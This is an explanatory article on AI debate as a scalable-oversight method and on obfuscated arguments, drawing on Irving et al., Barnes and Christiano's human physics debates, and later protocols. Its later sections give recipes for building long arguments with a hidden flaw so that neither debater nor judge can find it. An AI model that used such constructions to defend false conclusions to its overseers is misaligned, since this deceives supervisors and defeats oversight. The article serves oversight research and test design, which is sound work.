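# Testing whether AI debate survives obfuscated arguments

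## Debate between AI systems and arguments neither side can check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. The verdict serves as a training signal, so over many debates each system learns to argue in whatever way wins. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback on work too large or difficult for people to check directly.

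*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a long change to some software. A second system, reviewing it, says that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The two trace the function, disagree about a library it calls, and end up disputing which version of that library runs in production. A person can look that up in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

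This works only if the reviewer can find the error in the code. Sometimes a debater can defend a false conclusion with an argument so large that the opponent knows it must contain a mistake but cannot find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of ordinary human feedback. A person can show a system how to do an easy task. For a harder one, such as a robot's backflip, the person may be unable to demonstrate it but can still judge whether an attempt looks right. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticisms might also be wrong, so something would have to criticize those in turn. This regress leads to debate, in which two systems keep answering each other until the remaining dispute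 is small enough for the person to settle.

A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, what a debater may challenge and how the judge scores the result. In the simplest version, from 2018, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting a falsehood pass. Both debaters can be copies of one model. After training, the developers can use the model's first answer without running the debate.

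Debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues put as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They wrote that whether it holds for people or trained models in a given setting is an empirical question. In training, nobody tells either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters, however, assign one debater to be honest and the other to be dishonest, because an honest debater who beats every liar shows that honesty is the winning strategy.

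"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a neural network judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them honest, committed to rival labels and took turns choosing the pixels. But each game lasted only six moves, and before each move the debaters searched thousands of continuations with full access to the judge. The games involved no large argument in which a mistake could go unnoticed.

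### Narrowing an argument to one step

The full reason for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. That path can stand for the whole tree because an opponent chose it. If a strong opponent attacks the weakest spot it can find and that spot holds, this is evidence that the spots it passed over would hold too. A recursive debate makes this process explicit in its protocol. One debater splits a claim into smaller statements (subclaims), the debate continues on just one of them, and the splitting repeats until the judge can decide.

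Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with prime numbers. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes lie below 100. The answer is 25, but the dishonest debater says 26. The dishonest debater must then give a count for each half, and since the two counts must add up to 26, at least one is false. Suppose they are 15 for the numbers below 50, which is correct, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. The honest debater picks the upper half, the dishonest debater splits that, and they continue until, after about seven halvings, only one number is in dispute. If that number is 91, the dishonest debater must claim that it is prime, and the judge can refute this by dividing 91 by 7 to get 13.

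The judge has done some addition and tested one number. A range a million times longer would add only about twenty halvings to the debate.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues made the power of this narrowing precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions grow longer. Alone, H can only answer questions that are easy to solve. If one system proposes an answer x to question q, the judge can answer any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If a second system replies with y, the judge can answer questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each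 further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem. Under optimal play, then, a judge who can do only quick checks gets correct answers to questions much too hard for the judge to answer alone. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report an extension of the protocol that covers a still larger class.

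Optimal play can require an infeasible amount of computation. In the prime-counting debate, the honest side must count primes itself to know which half contains the false count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps for numbers of n binary digits. At 200 digits that is about 2 to the power 100 steps, which no computer will ever carry out. The theorem keeps the judge's work small but doesn't limit the debaters' work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) attributes the problem to the requirement that the opponent determine which subproblems are flawed, which can be far harder than producing them. The paper calls this "a serious obstacle" for debaters with bounded computation.

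Irving and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They called the complexity results analogies, listed the assumption of unlimited debaters among the things a better theory should fix, and asked whether a debater might make a statement with a hidden flaw that the other fails to point out. They hoped that trained models would have compact ways of understanding a problem, which would let them find the weak point without working through the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano, who had shared that hope, concluded that it was too optimistic. In their analysis, debaters who run in polynomial time can be relied on only for a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the questions whose answer has a proof short enough for a debater to write out whole and for a fast checker to verify, and recursive debate was supposed to make writing out the whole proof unnecessary.

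### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano reached this view in 2020 after running debates between people, mostly over physics problems. By their definition, an argument is obfuscated when four things are true of it:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of faulty steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no naive way of going through it is likely to hit a faulty step.
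- Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are.

A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it, because the debater may have reached the answer by another route. For example, a physicist who has solved a problem by a symmetry argument can be sure that a forty-step calculation with a different result contains an error, but the symmetry argument does not help find the faulty step.

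The honest debater can therefore say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and recursive debate handles that reply badly. Suppose the argument splits in two at each of ten levels, giving 1,024 final steps, one of which is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every split will reach the false step in one debate out of 1,024. If the judge decides on the final step alone, the dishonest debater wins all the others, and training rewards dishonesty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the complexity theory of debate, concludes that the honest side can win reliably only by checking every step, which removes the benefit of recursion.

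Barnes and Christiano add a further condition: the problem arises when the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that any flaw in the argument for the right answer would have been found by now. If the honest debater could do so, the dishonest debater's failure to find a flaw would be some evidence that the argument is sound. There are several reasons the honest debater may be unable to persuade the judge. A flaw may really have been able to stay hidden, or the honest debater may not know whether it could. The honest debater may also know that it could not, but only through an intuition that comes from seeing hundreds of such problems and is hard to explain to a layperson.

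### The RSA-2048 example

The standard illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes and has 2,048 binary digits. Fast tests such as Miller-Rabin can show that such a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer.

In Barnes and Christiano's version, the debaters dispute whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. The honest debater cites a primality test showing that it is composite, and defends the test with two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test's composite results are always correct. The dishonest debater also makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X, choosing X so that the two claims look equally likely to be false.

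Both debaters know that at least one of the claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which to attack. If it could pick the right side every time, it could factor the number, since about a thousand correct choices in a row would narrow the search to a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same trick with many intervals instead of two, each of which the dishonest debater can split again on request with almost no effort.

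Barnes and Christiano do not believe that this particular argument would defeat debate, because it looks suspicious. The honest debater could explain to the judge that people can check the proof behind a primality test but that factoring a huge number is very hard, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the proof but very weak evidence for an argument whose mistake can be found only by factoring. A reader of the post also asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest side's proof. That objection seems right for a proof of ordinary length, and it weakens the example further. The example still proves that a dishonest strategy that takes little computation can force the honest side into an intractable search. It leaves open whether the same can happen with arguments that don't look suspicious, and for that Barnes and Christiano rely on their physics debates, where the dishonest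 arguments had no such recognizable structure.

### The mirror case

A judge who distrusts any large argument once the opponent insists that it contains a mistake may reject correct arguments, because a dishonest debater can say the same about them. Both debaters may know that a conclusion is right, but the argument for it may be long and conjunctive, meaning that it needs all or nearly all of its steps to be true. The dishonest debater can then claim that the argument has enough flaws to fail, admit to being unable to locate them, and urge the judge to be cautious.

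The two situations look nearly the same to the judge. In both, one debater says the chance of a flaw in a complicated argument is low enough to trust it, and the other says the chance is too high. The steps that the judge checks are always correct in the mirror case and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

Checking a few steps of a long argument tells a judge very little about whether one of the others is false. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that all 1,024 final steps of the earlier argument are true and that exactly one is false. The judge checks ten at random and finds them all correct. This would always happen if the argument were correct, but it would also happen about 99% of the time if one step were false, so the judge's confidence in the argument rises only from 50% to a little over 50.2%. To reach odds of ten to one in its favor, the judge would have to check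 more than 900 steps. Barnes and Christiano remark that with a budget for that much checking, one might as well have both debaters write out their arguments in full and run a checker over them.

Random checks are more likely to catch an error if a false conclusion needs many false steps. With 100 false steps among the 1,024, ten random checks would find at least one about 65% of the time. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano would still trust debate on arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors don't change the conclusion. They doubt that many important decisions rest on either kind.

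A reader also proposed that the honest debater could open a debate about the argument itself, and contend that it is the sort of argument a person builds to hide a mistake. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion are often like "approaching it this way feels messy." An argument can look wrong to every physicist in the room and still succeed if none of them can explain why to the judge.

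### What theory leaves to experiment

It is uncertain whether trained debaters will find such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation a "likely attractor state" in some settings because it emerged in the earlier debates between people without anyone trying to produce it. This is thin evidence about language models, which might be better at obfuscation than people are, or might win more easily by other means. People also disagree about how often obfuscation is possible. One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that the dishonest debater has to spread the possible error thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard elsewhere, and perhaps we could recognize where it is hard. The response was that weak forms turn up often, for instance whenever the task is to find the best of something and more thinking would find a better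 one. Most of those cases differ from factoring, where a partial search yields nothing, because an opponent with more computing time can produce the better answer.

It is also not known how well judges can tell an obfuscated argument from a matched honest argument, meaning a correct one of the same size and shape. When a reader asked Barnes and Christiano whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in their transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically." As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test built around planted flaws, meaning errors whose position is known to the experimenter but not to the debaters.

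Newer protocols aim to make the obfuscated argument lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest side can win with an efficient strategy, and the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shifts the burden of locating an error onto the debater who made the argument. The proofs concern idealized players, so experiments need to measure whether trained models play closely enough to that ideal. They also need to measure how often correct arguments as large as the obfuscated ones survive, because a protocol that rejected every large argument would defeat the dishonest debater too.

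## The human debates of 2019 and 2020 in which the problem appeared

The evidence that obfuscated arguments occur in practice comes from debates between people, which a team at OpenAI began in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, an early 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of this work. Barnes and Christiano continued the account in a December 2020 post, which defined the obfuscated argument.

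Human experts stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and a layperson stood in for the supervisor. Some of the difficulty of supervision also arises between people. If an employer hires a physicist and pays by how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that get honest answers out of human experts might also work in training an AI system. If nobody could find such rules for people, the team expected trouble with machines too.

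### Questions and debaters

In each debate, one expert defended the correct answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing, but a skilled debater can argue convincingly for a rise or a fall. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in quotations. They preferred physics because the judge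 has to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

They looked for questions with these properties:

- Smart, attentive judges often get the answer wrong, while debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters understand the problem well enough to follow which claims in a debate are correct.
- No simple, knock-down argument settles it.
- It needs little formal mathematics. (The team was fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.)
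- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only from observation.
- One answer is clearly right to anyone who understands the problem.

Some promising questions failed the last two tests. Videos show what a slinky does in certain counterintuitive situations, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for it, so the debaters could argue only from the videos. Other questions turned out to be underspecified when someone trying to write the dishonest argument found a reasonable case for a different answer. To deal with the remaining ambiguity, the team later added a question-definer, a person who knew as much physics as a judge and told the debaters what the wording meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

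The ideal question was the easiest one on which debate should have worked but did not. Choosing questions this way helps find flaws in a protocol, but a failure rate on these questions would be a poor estimate of how often debate fails on physics questions in general.

### From crowd statistics to quick trials

The original plan was closer to a conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, many workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts, and the team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before they saw any arguments. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could support either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

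The team stopped using crowd workers as judges, partly because even those screened for ability rushed, and partly because judges seemed to need more interaction with the debaters. But very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the debate still did not reliably reach the right answer.

Measuring the protocol precisely made little sense at that stage. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage large enough for participants to notice, and a 90% threshold is much quicker to check than a small difference from a baseline. So they held debates mostly among themselves, looked for ways the dishonest side could succeed, wrote a rule against each one and tried again. Once a protocol seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions, outside opponents and bounties. This is a sensible way to debug rules, but it produces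 a list of problems and remedies with very little quantitative data.

The team later used crowd workers again, with stricter screening. Barnes and Christiano found that workers from Positly, a recruitment service for online studies, gave poor judgments, at least partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. The team wrote a short test of attention and critical reasoning and paired it with a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one of the easy physics problems wrong. The physics requirement excluded people who might have been able to settle the question without the debate.

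### Evasion and the structured round

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often evade challenges by refusing to be precise. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and added a new question to gain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points. The debates went especially badly when the dishonest debater chose how to break the problem down, because a series of true statements inside a misleading framework can lead to a wrong answer.

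The team responded by making the debates recursive. Under the rules from the end of 2019, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, limited to 250 characters including the claim they are defending. Each then writes objections to the other's argument. The debater facing an objection either concedes the point or challenges it, and a new round begins on one of the challenged objections. The judge decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate. Because both debaters have to build a case and can attack the other's, neither gains from moving last or from only criticizing. The team had no settled rule for choosing which objection to pursue, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative.

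The researchers told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. A judge who caught a debater in a lie could therefore stop weighing arguments and declare the other debater the winner. The judge could also accept anything on which both debaters agreed.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Once debates narrowed to short claims, the dishonest side began to exploit ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice that remains. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but this does not make the water spill over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would, but there is no such increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever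 step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this is hard to do in 250 characters for someone who has never thought about displacement.

The remedy was cross-examination. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Barnes recalled first wanting debaters to write down at the start every claim they might need. This was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead.

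With AI debaters this is easy to arrange. The developers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the debate since then. The opponent may ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement is that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air. If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater can point out that the air does not sink lower in the water, because it escapes. If the answers keep changing, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A dishonest debater must therefore either commit to one version of the argument, in which the flaw has a fixed place, or risk being caught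 contradicting itself.

In the idealized theory, cross-examination also takes debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed substitutes, one of which was backtracking. A debater who gets an unexpected answer in cross-examination can return the debate to the opponent's original statement, hold the opponent to the new answer, and replay from there. Once a debate runs to its end without another replay, each debater has been able to predict the other's answers, which is equivalent to both having committed to them in advance. Backtracking requires good faith, since a debater who is about to lose could otherwise send the debate back forever.

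The other substitute was a team of two. In the 2019 version, which the researchers had not yet tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate begins. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement, along with any notes Bob has made, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that rates its chance of convincing the judge below 50% should accuse its opponent with or without grounds. A simpler version existed by December 2020. In it, the partner has seen the debate only up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination in the debater's place, which gives debaters a reason to write clear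 notes.

### Misleading implications, loops and probabilities

A dishonest debater can also make claims that are each correct but together suggest something false. If the rules require the debate to continue on one of those claims, the honest debater has nothing to attack. The team added a question to every round: given everything in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose to continue on that question, which Barnes and Christiano call the meta-debate. The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, and instead had them pick the better of two rival answers to a question. They made this change because even a simple sentence can have an unclear truth value. For example, "the king of France is bald" could be false, or it could have no truth value, because France has no king.

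Another problem was looping. If the debater who picks the next topic is chosen at random, the dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. The team made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. If neither agrees, the debate ends, and if both agree, one is selected at random. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows of a mistake can give up points several times, because reaching the mistake wins them back. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument can keep giving up points but will never reach a mistake.

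Debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If whoever is closer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, and training rewards overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe, and trained for expected score instead of wins. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the dishonest debater beats the honest one by about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses by about 5.3 points when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

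The honest debater may know that two of the opponent's claims, A and B, cannot both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each claim a separate probability of 50% does not express this. The team therefore had both debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers from the debater who asked it were correct. The honest debater could then give A a probability of 50% and, assuming A is true, give B a probability of 0%.

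### Arguments too big for either debater

At the end of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had already encountered an early form of the obfuscated argument, which they called the long computation problem. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, even when the argument was too long or confusing for either debater to follow.

An example came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction or other energy loss, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was pretty sure that this was wrong but could not point to the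 flaw.

The team did not want to rely on the judge finding the perpetual motion argument more convincing, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar field.

However, the Bernoulli argument has only about five steps, and someone who knew more about fluids could presumably have checked them all, so it was not too large to search.

In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to try to break the protocol. Barnes wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, preferably people who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour, on the harder *Thinking Physics* problems and a few probability puzzles. Screened judges from Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round. If the protocol survived, the next step would probably be to recruit more opponents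 or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that they had no fix for arguments whose flaws neither debater could find. Barnes told Filan that they had solved problems such as ambiguity by changing the mechanism, but that this one needed a completely different approach.

The existing rules fail here. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater commit to one version of the argument, but an obfuscated argument can be clear and consistent, so the dishonest debater can commit to all of it without knowing where the flaw is. The meta-debate does not help when the subclaims, if true, would support the conclusion. Recursion payments favor a debater who knows where the mistake is, but an honest debater who has to guess will make the payment and usually end up at a correct step. A scoring rule at least lets the honest debater put a small doubt on every step,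 but the debaters then disagree so little about any one step that a judge can hardly tell who is closer to the truth.

### The published argument trees

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated argument trees for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers below a node should together imply the dishonest answer at that node. The tree has a flaw wherever that implication fails, or wherever a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. To build such a tree, the dishonest debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking over every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

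For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew two partial trees for correct answers. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. For the honest debater to win on these steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

A logarithmic scoring rule gives a similar figure. Suppose the honest debater assigns a step a 99.9% probability of being true and the dishonest debater assigns it 96%. The rule favors the honest debater only if the judge believes the step is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. A judge who is 97% sure, a high level of confidence for a layperson on a physics question, would side with the dishonest debater. Doubts this small also add up over a long argument. If each of 30 steps had an independent 96%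 chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 29% of the time. The dishonest debater can therefore agree that each step is probably right and still claim that the argument as a whole probably contains an error.

The other tree for a correct answer, on a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a final step. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided node 9, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest side would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. So even experts can write an unsound tree for a correct answer.

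Barnes and Christiano were not hopeful that obfuscated trees could be recognized by their difference from how people actually reason. An honest expert may have reached the answer through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson cannot check. The expert then has to construct an argument for the debate that is just as unlike the original reasoning.

They also linked to several free-text debates in which the dishonest side used obfuscation. They acknowledge that these examples are weaker because a dishonest debater with free text already has many other ways to confuse the judge.

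### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano wrote that a dishonest debater can "frequently" create these situations, and that as far as they could tell, a debater could do so for every physics question they had been studying. They did not report how many debates they ran, how many the dishonest side won, or how many of those wins came from obfuscation. They also gave no results from the outside opponents Barnes had set out to recruit.

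The evidence consists of examples and the judgment of the people who made them. Essentially one team chose the questions, wrote the rules, built the dishonest argument trees and decided that they looked like honest ones. Without a systematic search by other experts, it is hard to know whether the flaws were well hidden or whether these particular debaters missed them.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes acknowledged that the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and become convinced enough to move on to other work, but that the result was "really not very solid." Barnes also thought familiarity with the subject would matter. In mechanics, an argument might look suspicious to Barnes because an energy argument is usually simpler, but in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

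Barnes hoped that someone would test whether obfuscated arguments exist and whether people can distinguish them from honest ones. Debates between people can confirm the problem, but a negative result might not be very convincing. People do not usually think in this way and may be bad at inventing such arguments, whereas a debater trained to do so could become very good at it.

The original material is hard to re-examine. Readers of the December post said they could not open some of the linked documents, including one in which Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Another reader asked for a dataset of the questions, arguments and counterclaims, but no reply appears under the post.

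As of October 2026, nobody appears to have since released or replicated these debates. Later experiments with human debaters have mainly used reading comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports high judge accuracy but says this may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters who had not found the strongest strategies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites the OpenAI debates in its list of open research problems and asks for small trial experiments to improve the design of such studies. In a related list, it asks for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could win by obfuscation.

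*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still cites the 2020 post as the source of the problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a new experiment with human judges, but it mentions obfuscated arguments in a review of earlier theoretical work. Anyone who wants to test a protocol against such arguments will probably have to build them from scratch.

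## Building arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano described two ways to build an obfuscated argument, one in ordinary language and one in formal logic. The ordinary-language method produces arguments like the ones people really have, but the writer cannot tell how many steps are false. The logical version always has exactly one false step, which makes it easier to analyze but much less like a real dispute.

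### The recipe in ordinary language

The writer starts with an answer to defend, which may be true or false, and picks a related subclaim. The subclaim should be probably true if the answer is true, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is false. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantive enough to help support the answer if everyone wrongly assumes it is true. The writer argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure.

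The flaw is hidden because the honest debater thinks the subclaim is equally likely to be true or false. If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it does not imply the answer. A debater who was sure the subclaim was false would attack it, and one who was sure it was true would attack the inference. At 50%, the debater has no reason to prefer either attack.

Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a long lease lets the tenant renew. A useful subclaim is that "the term" in clause 31 includes extensions. If the lease did allow renewal, "the term" would probably include them. Since the lease does not, "the term" may or may not include them, and the mistake could be in the reading of clause 31 or in the step from clause 31 to a right of renewal. The honest debater may know from a letter signed by both parties that the tenant cannot renew, but the letter does not cover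 clause 31.

After many repetitions, either the writer is defending something true, or the writer has collected many relevant false claims and may assume all of them, which makes a wrong answer easy to defend. But the recipe relies on the writer's estimates, and a subclaim that seems 50% likely to the writer may be obviously false to another expert. The writer also does not know where the flaws in the finished argument are.

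### The same recipe in formal logic

In formal logic, the statement A ⇒ F (A implies F) is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, Barnes and Christiano choose a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert two statements:

- A
- A ⇒ F

Together, A and A ⇒ F prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two statements is false. The false one is A ⇒ F if A is true, and A otherwise.

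The debater then defends A with a fresh proposition B, and A ⇒ F with a fresh proposition C, each again with a 50% chance of being true. This gives four statements:

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Every later split follows the same pattern. To defend a statement X, the debater picks a new proposition Y and asserts both Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X.

If X is true, the new statements Y ⇒ X and ¬Y ⇒ X are both true, because an implication that ends in a true statement is always true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false. The false one is Y ⇒ X when Y is true and ¬Y ⇒ X when Y is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. The other is true because it starts from a false statement.

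So a true statement always splits into two true statements, and a false one splits into one true and one false. The first split produces one false statement, and each later level also has exactly one. A tree with d levels of splitting therefore has 2^d final statements, or leaves, of which exactly one is false. The position of the false leaf depends on whether one new proposition at each level is true. If these propositions are independent and have even odds of being true, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

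The debater needs the more complicated pattern after the first split. If it defended a true claim A by asserting B and B ⇒ A, B might be false, and false leaves would appear all over the tree.

At depth 5 there are 32 leaves, so checking one at random finds the false one 3.1% of the time. The chance rises in proportion to the number of leaves checked, so a 90% chance of finding the flaw requires checking 29 leaves.

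The formula (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X means "Y or X", and Y ⇒ X means "not Y, or X". Given that F is false, each leaf at depth 5 rules out one combination of answers to five yes-or-no questions. Together the leaves rule out every combination, and the false leaf is the one that rules out the true combination. The factoring argument has the same structure, because it rules out every range in which a factor could lie.

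The flaw stays hidden only as long as the debaters cannot find out whether the fresh propositions are true. An honest debater who learns whether A is true knows which half of the tree contains the flaw, and four more such answers identify the false leaf. If an experimenter fills the tree with facts that a model can look up, the search takes one step per level, or five steps for 32 leaves and ten for 1,024. A second weakness is that the conclusion depends on every leaf, a property that the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* penalizes.

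### How the experimenter can know more than the debaters

To score a test, the experimenter has to know which step is false, but by definition neither debater can know. If an expert writes the argument by the ordinary-language recipe, nobody knows where the flaw is, and if the dishonest debater inserts an error, that debater knows. The experimenter therefore needs an advantage over both debaters, and there are at least three ways to get one.

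An experimenter can build the problem backwards by choosing two secret primes and multiplying them. If the primes are large enough, the debaters cannot factor the product. The dishonest debater can then argue, as in the RSA-2048 example, that the product is prime because it has no factor in any of 1,024 intervals that together run from 2 to its square root. Only the smaller prime lies in that range, so exactly one of the 1,024 claims is false, and the experimenter knows which.

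The same primes can supply propositions for the logic tree. Proposition A might be that a certain digit in the middle of the smaller prime, written in binary, is a 1. A tree of depth 5 needs 31 propositions, so 31 such digits would be enough. The judge could not check the leaves, so the experimenter would have to look up the disputed one in the answer key. Both constructions follow from the definition, but nobody appears to have run debates on them. An experimenter using them would have good control over the flaw, but would learn little about how judges handle arguments in physics or law, where there is no known hard problem to make them suspicious.

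An experimenter can plant an error by changing one step in a correct proof, calculation or program. This gives more natural arguments, but changing a step in the proof of a true theorem does not make the theorem false. The debaters would then be arguing over a bad argument for a right answer, which is a different problem. To avoid this, the error has to make the conclusion wrong as well.

It is easier to build an argument with a hidden flaw about a program, because a single planted bug makes the claim that the program meets its specification false, and a single input can prove that it's false. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an edit to worked mathematical solutions that replaces every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong number, so the reasoning stays consistent and supports the wrong answer.

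Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes debaters would make on their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 of a model's failed multiplication attempts and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each at the point where the model went wrong. Nearly all the model's real mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. But training on artificial errors failed to get models to correct themselves, so planted errors may be a poor substitute for real ones even when the individual errors closely resemble each other.

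**Using arguments later found wrong.** Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Such errors are good candidates for hidden flaws because their authors made them unknowingly, and the correction shows the experimenter where they are. But the debaters may have seen the correction in their training data. The author may also have repaired the proof, in which case the theorem was true all along.

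### What existing datasets lack

Researchers have published several collections of arguments with labeled errors since 2025. Most were made to test whether models can find errors, so it is fine for them to include errors that a good model finds, but such errors are a serious defect in a test of obfuscation.

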